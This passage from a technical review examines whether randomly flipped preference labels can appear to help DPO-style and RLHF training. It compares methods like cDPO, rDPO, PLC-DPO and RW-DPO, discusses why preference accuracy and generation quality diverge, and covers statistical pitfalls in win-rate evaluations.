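| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Preference accuracy (in %) on held-out pairs without added flips gives nearly the reverse order:

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean with flips |
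|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| cDPO | – | 65.6 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 66.2 |
| rDPO | – | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| PLC-DPO | 64.0 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| RW-DPO | 65.1 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 |

On the same flipped labels, label smoothing (cDPO), which compresses margins, lowered DPO's win rate by 2.0 to 5.1 points and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 points. rDPO, which expands margins, raised the win rate by 3.5 to 5.5 points and lowered accuracy by up to 1.0 point. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO showed the same pattern as rDPO, with the largest changes.

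These results don't show that corruption helps. Both selective methods already beat DPO on unflipped labels, and PLC-DPO's win rate hardly changed as more labels were flipped. RW-DPO's win rate rose by 2.3 points between no labels flipped and 30% flipped, but that rise has a standard error of about 1.7 points across the three seeds.

After one epoch, the results for generated text and accuracy conflict even more. The generated text is still compared with text from a model trained with DPO for two epochs on unflipped labels.

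| Flip rate | DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 37.8 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| 10% | 65.5 | 33.6 | 44.8 | 46.2 |
| 20% | 65.7 | 30.1 | 40.2 | 40.1 |
| 30% | 65.9 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 31.6 |

Flipping labels raised DPO's accuracy by 1.2 points, several times the variation between seeds, but cut its win rate by 11.4 points. In this run, corrupted labels improved the model's predictions but made its generated text worse.

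PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also lost most of their resistance to flips when training lasted only one epoch, about 310 updates in this experiment. Cho and colleagues trained the same model for one epoch on a set about three times as large, or roughly 1,000 updates, and PLC-DPO held up well. Against DPO trained on unflipped labels, it won 66.9% of comparisons with no labels flipped, 65.6% with 10% flipped, 71.3% with 20% and 61.9% with 30%. The apparent gain at 20% is uncertain because each figure comes from 80 prompts and has a standard error of about five points.

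### Which part of PLC-DPO matters

Cho and colleagues also trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four datasets without adding label flips. PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Its average win rate was 74.3% on HH-Golden, 60.7% on UltraFeedback, and close to 50% on Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k.

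To find the source of the gain, the team removed parts of the method and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B again. These are mean win rates (in %) against DPO on four benchmarks:

| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0 |
| No tie loss | 57.6 |
| No running calibration of margins | 57.5 |
| Down-weighting only, with no reversal or tie loss | 53.4 |
| No reversal | 51.6 |
| Rescaled margins only | 51.2 |
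| No warm-up or confidence gate | 48.9 |

Reversal appears to contribute most of the gain if it starts late enough. The tie loss adds little. But the team chose these four benchmarks because they showed the clearest differences between variants, and the full method averages only 54.2% over all seven. RW-DPO matched PLC-DPO after two epochs without reversing any label, so down-weighting alone may be enough if a method chooses the right pairs and trains for long enough.

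### Uniform smoothing on ordinary labels

Luo and colleagues tested cDPO only on data with flipped labels, so their results don't show whether smoothing helps on data without added errors. Cho and colleagues tested this with three models and seven benchmarks. cDPO beat DPO in 3 of the 21 combinations and had a mean win rate of 46.1%. Two of those wins were on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts, and the third was a win rate of 51.5%.

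There is little other evidence for a gain. In the earlier comparison by Liang and colleagues, cDPO without added flips came out ahead in one of six cases. The loss that Sun and colleagues call rDPO may actually be cDPO. If so, smoothing raised the two AlpacaEval 2 scores by 0.4 and 0.1 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.2, so there was no clear gain or loss.

Informative soft labels do not seem to fix cDPO's weakness at generation. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, a large language model estimated the preference probability for each pair in datasets of summaries, dialogue and plans. When moderately confident labels dominated the data, cDPO trained on these probabilities performed poorly at generation despite its accuracy at classifying preferences. GDPO, which gives less influence to pairs with nearly even preferences, produced better responses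 than training on binary labels.

These results weigh against uniform smoothing, but they do not rule out a small benefit. cDPO usually appears as a baseline in papers that propose another method, and baselines rarely get much tuning. Luo and colleagues also set the smoothing rate equal to the flip rate, which compresses the margins twice. A fairer test would compare several small, separately tuned smoothing rates on ordinary labels.

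### Do the methods correct wrong labels?

The gains from PLC-DPO and RW-DPO could come from correcting wrong labels, from regularization, or from sharpening preferences the model already has. Cho and colleagues favor correction, citing two measurements. With 20% of labels flipped, the average flip weight $q_{\text{flip}}$ was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than a random unflipped one, was 0.731, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

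The second measurement concerns errors that were in the data from the start. A separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and $q_{\text{flip}}$ predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. These labels count as errors only by the standard of that reward model, which was also the main judge of the generated text.

Luo and colleagues got a quite different result when they applied PLC-DPO's formula to the final model. The reversed label received about 11% of the weight on average, with almost the same share for flipped and unflipped pairs. The two findings may be compatible. Cho and colleagues trained for one epoch and computed each flip weight before the model had learned from that pair. Luo and colleagues computed theirs after the model had trained on every pair twice, by which time it may have fitted the wrong labels along with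 the right ones.

Detection also depends on which labels are wrong. When Cho and colleagues flipped mainly hard pairs, the AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter model was 0.29 with 5% of labels flipped and 0.59 with 30%. At the lower rate, PLC-DPO gave flipped pairs less flip weight than intact ones. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on any method that uses one label per pair. Even when the true margin $d$ is known and a flip has a 50% chance, the best possible test misclassifies the label with probability $\sigma(-|d|)$, which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Human errors cluster in close calls, where the margin is small and errors are hardest to detect.

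RW-DPO's corrections were better targeted but too small to explain its results. With 30% of labels flipped, it reduced the weight of 30% of the flipped pairs and 13% of the others. Across all pairs, flipped pairs lost an average of 8.5% of their weight and unflipped pairs lost 3.5%. While margins are small, a pair with weight $w$ keeps $2w-1$ of its influence on training, so the flipped pairs' share of the total influence fell only from 30% to about 28%. Judging by its scores at 20% and 30%, DPO would win roughly 36% of comparisons at a 28% flip rate, whereas RW-DPO won 55.1% at 30%.

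Correcting every added flip would not explain that score either, because it would only restore the unflipped data, on which DPO scores 50% by definition. Anything above 50% must come from something else, such as correcting errors already in UltraFeedback. But a method that removed many wrong labels should also predict clean test labels better than DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's accuracy on clean test labels was 4.3 points lower than DPO's, and RW-DPO's was 4.1 points lower.

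PLC-DPO achieves its highest average win rate on HH-Golden, but this is also hard to attribute to label correction, because the two responses in each pair differ so much in quality that few labels can be wrong.

### Reversing suspect labels in reward models

Stronger evidence for correction comes from older work on reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH, each with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the preferred response's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

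These averages tracked GPT-4's judgments closely. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the labels among the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, 54% among pairs with averages near zero, and 96% among those with the highest averages. A reward model trained only on the lowest tenth of the training pairs performed worse than chance. Training on the same pairs with their labels reversed improved accuracy on the validation set. The report warns that flipping and smoothing labels work only if developers can identify the noisy pairs accurately.

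The reward models then guided PPO without a KL penalty. Late in training, the policy's divergence from its starting point rose rapidly and erratically with the ordinary reward model, whereas it rose steadily with reward models trained on corrected or softened labels. The wrong labels in HH had therefore made training less stable rather than regularizing it.

Later in the year, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported how the policies performed on dialogue and summaries. One method reversed the labels of the lowest tenth of pairs. Another added a margin to the loss to encourage a larger reward difference where the ten models' preference was clearer. The soft-label method set each target to the probability implied by the average reward difference, so a suspect label could get a target below 50%. Unlike uniform smoothing,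 this amounts to partial reversal. The table shows win rates (in %) against the policy from the ordinary reward model, with ties counted as half a win and 100 prompts per column.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries, same domain | Summaries, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added margin | 58.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 56.5 |
| Lowest 10% reversed | 78.0 | 50.0 | 55.5 | 59.0 |
| Reversal and margin | 76.5 | 56.0 | 71.0 | 59.0 |
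| Soft labels | 81.0 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 63.5 |

Reversing suspect labels greatly improved harmlessness but did not improve helpfulness. On summaries from the training domain, the added margin did much better than reversal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to lower noise in the summarization data, which left fewer errors to correct.

They also measured accuracy against two sets of labels, a check that would help with RW-DPO and PLC-DPO. The ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the corrected ones on the original validation labels, but not on labels from GPT-4. Some of its apparent advantage therefore came from predicting the annotators' mistakes. Relabelling the UltraFeedback test set with an independent judge would show how much of the accuracy loss in Luo and colleagues' experiment is real.

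### Do the methods regularize?

Uniform smoothing made the generated text worse at every flip rate that Luo and colleagues tried. If the methods worked by keeping the model from fitting its labels too closely, smoothing should have helped too. It is a poor substitute for PLC-DPO in one respect, because it treats all pairs alike, but it does limit margins, and it should have produced some gain if limiting margins were useful.

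DPO may have overfit too little in this experiment for a regularizer to help. Its win rate on unflipped labels rose from 37.8% after one epoch to 50% after two, so the model was still improving. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about longer runs or settings where DPO overfits.

In one such setting, PLC-DPO behaved more like a regularizer. On the original HH data, every method that Cho and colleagues tested eventually made the model worse, which they attribute to the training responses being worse than what the model could already write. With PLC-DPO, the decline came much later. About 45% of the way through training, its win rate on HH prompts was 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the other methods. Ignoring or reversing labels that conflict with a capable starting model can evidently protect it from bad data. Random flips would not provide this protection, because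 it depends on which labels are ignored or reversed.

### Do the methods sharpen existing preferences?

DPO makes large updates on pairs that the model ranks against their labels. Weakening these updates lets the model move further in the direction it already favors, and reversing them pushes it in that direction. This could improve the generated text if the model's existing preferences are good and DPO has not yet strengthened them enough. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of results, and neither study tested it directly.

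Several results fit the idea that favoring larger margins may raise win rates. rDPO favors large margins most, followed by DPO and then cDPO, and their win rates follow the same order. More training also helped DPO considerably. On unflipped labels, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO won 48.5% and 48.8% of comparisons after one epoch, nearly as good as DPO after two. In a separate sweep with a 7-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO's win rate was 55.0% at a maximum correction strength of 0.25 and 62.4% at 0.95.

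In simulations by Luo and colleagues, some methods recovered the size of preferences better than DPO but ranked responses only about as well. They fitted linear preference models to data with known true weights and randomly flipped labels. The angle between the learned and true weights, which determines how well the model ranks responses, averaged 0.383 radians for DPO and between 0.374 and 0.391 for the other methods. The relative error, which also reflects the size of the weights, fell from 0.632 for DPO to 0.406 for rDPO and 0.381 for RW-DPO. cDPO had a larger relative error than DPO at every flip rate.

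The same simulations suggest how a model trained on flipped labels could beat one trained on clean labels. Luo and colleagues used very weak regularization because a penalty as strong as DPO's KL penalty would shrink every fit, and methods that inflate the weights could then appear more accurate than a fit on correct labels. If the KL penalty similarly shrinks DPO's fit on clean labels, or if that model is undertrained, a method that enlarges margins could beat it without correcting anything.

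Two observations count against the simplest version of this account. In Cho and colleagues' ablation, rescaling the margins alone gave a win rate of only 51.2%, so the choice of pairs must matter. A second epoch of DPO on unflipped labels raised accuracy from 64.7% to 66.7%, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both ended below 66.7%, so they did more than speed up ordinary training. Their accuracy was probably lower because they strengthened the model's own preferences where these conflicted with the labels.

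A direct test would be to train plain DPO on unflipped labels for longer, with several learning rates and values of β, and compare all methods at the same KL divergence from the reference model. If DPO then matched PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, the only advantage of those two methods would be stronger optimization. If a gap remained, a different model could choose which labels to weaken or reverse in a second test. The gain should depend on the trained model's own margins if it comes from sharpening, but grow with the number of wrong labels the other model finds if it comes from correction.

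## Why preference accuracy and generation quality come apart

Models trained with PLC-DPO and RW-DPO wrote better text than models trained with DPO but ranked fewer held-out pairs correctly. Other methods show the same pattern, and at least three mechanisms can produce it without any wrong labels. If randomly flipped labels triggered one of these mechanisms, they could improve a model's text even as its ranking accuracy fell.

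### Accuracy counts every pair equally

Preference accuracy gives a near-tie the same weight as a pair with one excellent and one useless response. Suppose a test set has 60 close pairs, where the better response leads by 0.2 in true reward, and 40 clear pairs, where it leads by 3. One model ranks 48 of the close pairs and 32 of the clear pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. Another ranks 33 and 38 correctly, for 71%. If each model picks the response it ranks higher in every pair, the first gains an average of 0.40 in true reward per pair over random picking, and the second gains 0.55.

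Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained two models that differ in much this way. Each of their extra labels marks which of two preference pairs has the stronger preference. It doesn't change which response is preferred within either pair.

Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker pair's margin $m_w$ as a hurdle for the stronger pair's margin $m_s$:

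$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoP}} = -\log\sigma\big(m_s - \bar m_w\big)$$

The bar means that training clips the weaker margin to between 0 and 10 and then treats it as a constant, so only the stronger pair produces a gradient. If the stronger pair's margin is 2 and the hurdle is 1.5, the gradient weight is 0.38, compared with 0.12 under plain DPO.

The random sampling variant draws two pairs and trains on the stronger one. The iterative sampling variant compares every pair with two weaker ones, so each pair gets equal training. Ignoring ties, the weaker half of the dataset supplies half of the gradients under iterative sampling but only a quarter under random sampling.

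The team trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with six seeds and took the strength labels from the dataset's AI-assigned scores. They used a larger reward model, UltraRM, to compare the generated text with text from plain DPO.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Win rate against DPO (%) | Correlation of margins with score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | – | 0.29 |
| DPO with score gaps as hurdles | 71.9 | 61.3 | 0.34 |
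| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0 | 57.8 | 0.24 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1 | 62.4 | 0.36 |

The iterative variant was more accurate than the random variant on close pairs and less accurate on clear ones. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted noisy weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. A judge not trained on UltraFeedback also favored the random variant, by 64.3% to 59.3%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the iterative variant had higher accuracy than the random variant (82% against 71%) but a lower win rate (56% against 63%).

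The iterative variant still beat plain DPO on both measures, so high accuracy doesn't in itself make the text worse. Longer training also separated the two measures. In a smaller experiment with 7,500 preference pairs, the team varied how many comparisons it built per pair, which also lengthened training. These are the results for iterative sampling:

| Comparisons per pair | Accuracy (%) | Win rate against DPO (%) |
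|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 55 |
| 2 | 67 | 68 |
| 4 | 65 | 77 |
| 8 | 64 | 75 |
| 16 | 63 | 69 |

When the number of comparisons increased from one to four, the win rate rose by 22 points while accuracy fell by 2. This happened without corrupted labels, so a similar pattern in a run with noisy labels is not evidence that the noise helped.

### Random labels for preference strength

Chittepu and colleagues also flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the strength labels. At 50%, the labels carry no information about which preference is stronger, yet the iterative variant's accuracy still rose slightly while its win rate fell. Both measures fell for the random variant. They attribute the rise in accuracy to a "regularizing effect" that reduces overfitting to comparisons among weak preferences.

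Another possible explanation is extra training on close pairs. Flipping a strength label moves the gradient from the stronger pair to the weaker one, so with iterative sampling and fully random labels, the weaker half of the dataset supplies about 67% of the gradients instead of 50%. The iterative variant was already gaining accuracy on close pairs, so training more on them could raise its accuracy further without any regularization. However, random labels also shift gradients towards weak pairs in the random variant, from 25% to 50%, and its accuracy fell slightly, so the shift can't be the whole explanation.

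In a second test, the flips fell mostly on pairs of similar strength. A label stayed correct with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\tau)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two score gaps and a higher temperature $\tau$ means more noise. As $\tau$ increased from 1 to 16, the iterative variant's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3%, while its win rate stayed between 54% and 56%. The random variant's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.5%, and its win rate rose from 56% to 59%.

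The random variant's text won more often when the labels were noisier, but the labels at $\tau = 1$ were already noisy, and the results by temperature have no error bars. In the main experiment, which added no noise, the same variant won 62.4% of comparisons. At $\tau = 16$, a label had a 44% chance of being flipped even when the score gaps differed by 4, so the noise affected clear cases too.

These flips are also much milder than flips of preference labels, because they never teach the model to prefer the worse response. Uniform preference flips affect strong preferences as often as weak ones and shrink large margins the most, whereas the random variant did well by emphasizing strong preferences. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that flipping only close pairs, which spares strong preferences, did about as much harm as uniform flipping.

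### Ranking given texts and writing new ones

Accuracy also depends on texts that the trained model may never write. On preference pairs from AlpacaFarm, Chen and colleagues found that four well-known preference-tuned models gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40–42% of cases. Length explains part of this, since preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. Adjusting for length raised the figure to 53–54%. Perfect optimization of the training objective would have produced accuracies 19 to 59 percentage points higher at typical values of β.

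DPO struggles to correct a ranking because it starts from the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as probable as the preferred one. DPO reverses the order only when the margin exceeds $\beta c$, which requires the loss on that pair to fall below

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

To correct a wrongly ranked pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.13 if $c = 20$, and to 0.007 if $c = 50$. For 100-token responses, $c = 20$ is a difference of only 0.2 in log-probability per token, so even mild errors in the reference model are hard to correct. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum.

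They also tracked accuracy and win rate through one epoch of training, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses. Both measures rose while the model's parameters were close to their starting values. As the parameters moved further from those values, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still decreasing. They suspect that increasing margins too much damages writing abilities the model learned in pretraining.

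Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. An update can improve the ranking of two responses in the data while moving probability to a worse response outside the data. Replacing the dataset with fresh samples from the current model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the DPO loss still measures how well the model predicts preferences rather than how good its responses are. They recommend choosing checkpoints by a measure other than the loss, such as win rate.

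Flipped labels could help here if they kept the model close to its starting point, but stopping training earlier does the same without wrong labels. In the PPO experiment by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, flipped labels moved the model further from its starting point.

The effect of flips can be calculated exactly for a simpler method, fine-tuning on the preferred response from each pair. Let $A(y)$ be the probability that people prefer response $y$ to a random response from the same model. If both responses in every pair come from the initial model, Zhang and Ranganath show that perfect fine-tuning gives a win rate against that model of

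$$\tfrac12 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$$

for each prompt. Suppose the model writes good and bad responses equally often, and people prefer a good one to a bad one 90% of the time. Then $A$ is 0.7 for good responses and 0.3 for bad ones, its variance is 0.04, and the win rate is 58%.

Flipping labels changes the chance that training selects a response from $A$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon$. Carrying this through the same calculation gives

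$$\tfrac12 + 2(1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$$

With 20% of labels flipped, the win rate in the example drops to 54.8%. Randomly flipping any share of labels below one half reduces the gain in proportion to that share, and the errors do not help the method.

### Rewards must vary across the model's own responses

The formula also shows that a model can learn only from differences among its own responses. The same is true of reinforcement learning by policy gradient, which samples responses and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable score (logit) $\theta_y$, which changes at the rate

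$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the model's responses. If all the common responses have nearly the same reward, the model barely changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the spread of these rewards the reward variance. It proves that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of the order of $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the learned one.

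An invented example shows how a less accurate reward model can teach faster:

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| B | 49% | 0.8 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| C | 49% | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| D | 1% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.4 |

The accurate reward model ranks all six possible pairs correctly, and the other ranks four correctly. But the accurate one gives almost the same reward to B and C, which make up nearly all of the language model's output, so its reward variance is 0.005, compared with 0.245 for the other. At the start of training without a KL penalty, the true reward rises almost 50 times as fast with the less accurate reward model. But training with that model eventually leads to B rather than A, so the accurate one produces a higher true reward if training lasts long enough.

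Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true rewards and the preference labels. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs sampled from the initial policy, and made a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. All rewards were on a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained models, the compressed one and the true reward.

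| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the increase in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

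The negative correlation for accuracy comes from only six models and depends heavily on the one that was deliberately compressed. Among the trained models, those with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's own responses. They were less accurate only on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. The advantage of less accurate reward models was also temporary, because the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall with further training. In best-of-n selection, which uses only the ranking of responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

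Randomly flipping preference labels shrinks the differences between rewards, much as the team did to make its slowest reward model, although rescaling can undo the shrinkage if it is uniform. With limited data, flips also make the learned scores more erratic, which adds variance. Because this extra variance is unrelated to quality, it makes the learned reward rise faster during training but not the true reward.

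Flips could increase useful variance when rewards are rescaled over a broad set of responses. They shrink large differences more than small ones, so after rescaling, the small differences among the policy's own responses take up more of the scale. At 20% flips, for example, margins of 0.5 and 5 both shrink, but the smaller goes from 10% to 22% of the larger. A developer could get the same effect without losing information by applying a compressing function to rewards learned from clean labels.

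### Reward errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves that some reward errors speed up learning. In its main example, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the model initially produces the mediocre response much more often than the best one, training on the true rewards makes the mediocre response dominate, and the model takes a long time to switch to the best one. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 prevents this.

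The formula for $\theta_y$ shows how. Suppose there is only one bad response and the starting probabilities are as follows.

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Rate of change of logit | Reward with the error | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.009 | 1 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 60% | 0.8 | +0.420 | −1 | −0.012 |
| Bad | 39% | −1 | −0.429 | −1 | −0.008 |

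With the true rewards, the average reward is 0.10, so both the best and the mediocre response are above average. But the mediocre response is 60 times as common as the best one, and its logit rises 47 times as fast. The probability of the best response therefore falls to about 0.03% before it recovers. With the error, only the best response is above average, and its probability rises from the start. It reaches 90% after about 40 units of training time, compared with more than 15,000 with the true rewards.

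The problem arises later in training, when the model writes the mediocre response almost every time and its rewards no longer vary. Reward variance at the start would suggest the opposite result, since it is 0.77 with the true rewards and 0.04 with the error.

Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on learning:

| Reward error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the model learns to produce the bad response |
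| A common bad response gets a middling reward | Harmful: learning can stall there |
| A response gets a wrong reward that is below the model's initial average | Harmless, unless it is the best response |
| A very rare response gets a wrong reward | Harmless |
| A common mediocre response gets a low reward | Helpful: the model avoids stalling there |

Which error helps depends on how the model represents the responses. If the mediocre response is similar to the best one, learning it may also make the best one more likely, in which case rewarding the mediocre response can be useful or even necessary. The theory also assumes a single prompt and exact gradients.

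An experiment with checkable instructions showed the helpful error in practice. Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two constraints in each response. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases, the model learned both constraints with half credit and failed without it, so withholding partial credit does not always help.

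The classification improves the evaluation of reward models only modestly. The team trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and tested a version of accuracy that ignores wrong rankings when the rejected responses score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

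The helpful error lowers the reward of a common mediocre response without lowering the reward of the rare best one, and random label flips are unlikely to produce it. In 100 pairs sampled from the model in the table, about 47 would compare the mediocre response with the bad one, and only about two would include the best response. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, most of those 47 labels will almost certainly still favor the mediocre response, but there is a 36% chance that at least one of the best response's two comparisons is mislabeled. Random flips therefore do the most damage to the reward of the best response.

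### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and the team varied their accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. They stopped PPO if the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew too large. They then scored the answers with three independent reward models.

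| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three model sizes, the best results came from reward models of intermediate accuracy. The team suggests that the most accurate ones had overfitted. Reward variance may explain part of the pattern, since the best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones. The best reward models for factuality, however, gave less variable rewards.

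The evidence for a paradox is weak. The judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models, so they could easily miss small improvements. The paper plots the results as surfaces over accuracy and training steps but doesn't report variation between repeated runs. When many reward models are compared, chance alone makes it unlikely that the most accurate one will come first. The team also lists the use of one dataset, small T5 models and one reward-model architecture as limitations.

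The less accurate reward models had been trained for fewer steps, not on worse labels, so their success would support stopping reward-model training early rather than corrupting labels. A reward model trained on flipped labels might have the same accuracy as one stopped early but make different errors.

Zhang and Ranganath compared a learned reward with an exact one. They relabelled two datasets, HH and OpenAssistant, with a judge model and treated its preferences as the truth. They then trained Pythia-2.8B with PPO, using either a reward model learned from these labels, with an accuracy of 81–83%, or the judge itself. These are the win rates (in %) against the initial model when the reward was on the logit scale that ordinary RLHF uses:

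| Dataset and reward | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, learned | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| HH, exact | 42.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
| OpenAssistant, learned | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| OpenAssistant, exact | 49.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 46.2 |

The learned reward did better in all eight cases, but the two rewards also differed in form. The learned reward model scored each response alone, while the judge compared each one with a single random response from the initial model, which made the reward noisier. The judge's reward was also a logit, which becomes extreme when the judge is very confident. When the reward was the judge's preference probability instead, the exact reward won 65–68% of comparisons on HH at the three lower values of β, about as many as the learned reward.

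Across all the settings, the final training loss predicted the win rate much better than whether the reward was learned or exact, so the difficulty was mainly in optimization. Flipped labels might compress extreme rewards, but using preference probabilities does this without making any label wrong.

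## Measurement errors that can look like a benefit from noise

A model trained on flipped labels can outscore one trained on clean labels even if the flips did harm. Chance, poor training of the clean-label model, a biased judge or wrong test labels can each cause this. Each can also create or exaggerate the pattern in which generated text seems to improve while preference accuracy falls.

### Few prompts and few training runs

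In the noise test by Cho and colleagues, ROPO shared PLC-DPO's apparent peak at 20% flips. These are win rates (in %) on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts, against DPO trained on unflipped labels:

| Method | No added flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| DrDPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
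| γ-PO | 52.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |

The two peaks at the same flip rate could be due to chance. A win rate near 50% on 80 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/80}$, or 5.6 points, so ROPO's 10-point rise between 10% and 20% flips is only 1.3 times the standard error of that difference. The peaks are also not independent evidence, because both methods used the same flipped dataset, the same prompts and the same opponent.

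Picking the best of several flip rates makes chance gains larger. If flips had no effect, the highest of four independent scores would still lie about one standard error above the true value on average, so the best of four flipped runs would beat the unflipped run by 5 to 6 points. Using the same prompts for every run would reduce this gap somewhat. PLC-DPO's best flipped run beat its unflipped run by 4.4 points, and ROPO's by about 6.

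Training runs also vary. Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO on unflipped labels with three random seeds and compared each model with the one from the first seed. The average win rate on Vicuna was 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. A model scores 50% against itself, so the other two must have scored about 35% and 39%. A reader who saw either of those scores alone would conclude that something had gone wrong in training, although the models differed only in their seed.

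On 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the same comparison averaged 46.9%, which implies about 45% for the other two seeds. The first seed therefore seems to have produced an unusually good model. A method looks worse than it is when compared with a model from a lucky seed, and better when that seed was unlucky.

Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by using three seeds for each method and three reference models. Even so, with 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate of 55.1% has a standard deviation of 2.9 points across seeds. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval is 48% to 62%, which includes all of RW-DPO's scores at lower flip rates.

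Each run needs about 800 prompts for a 5-point difference between two win rates near 50% to reach two standard errors, and about 5,000 for a 2-point difference. Comparing the runs prompt by prompt usually lowers these numbers. More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. Only more seeds can average that out, including for the run without flipped labels.

### Weak baselines and moving opponents

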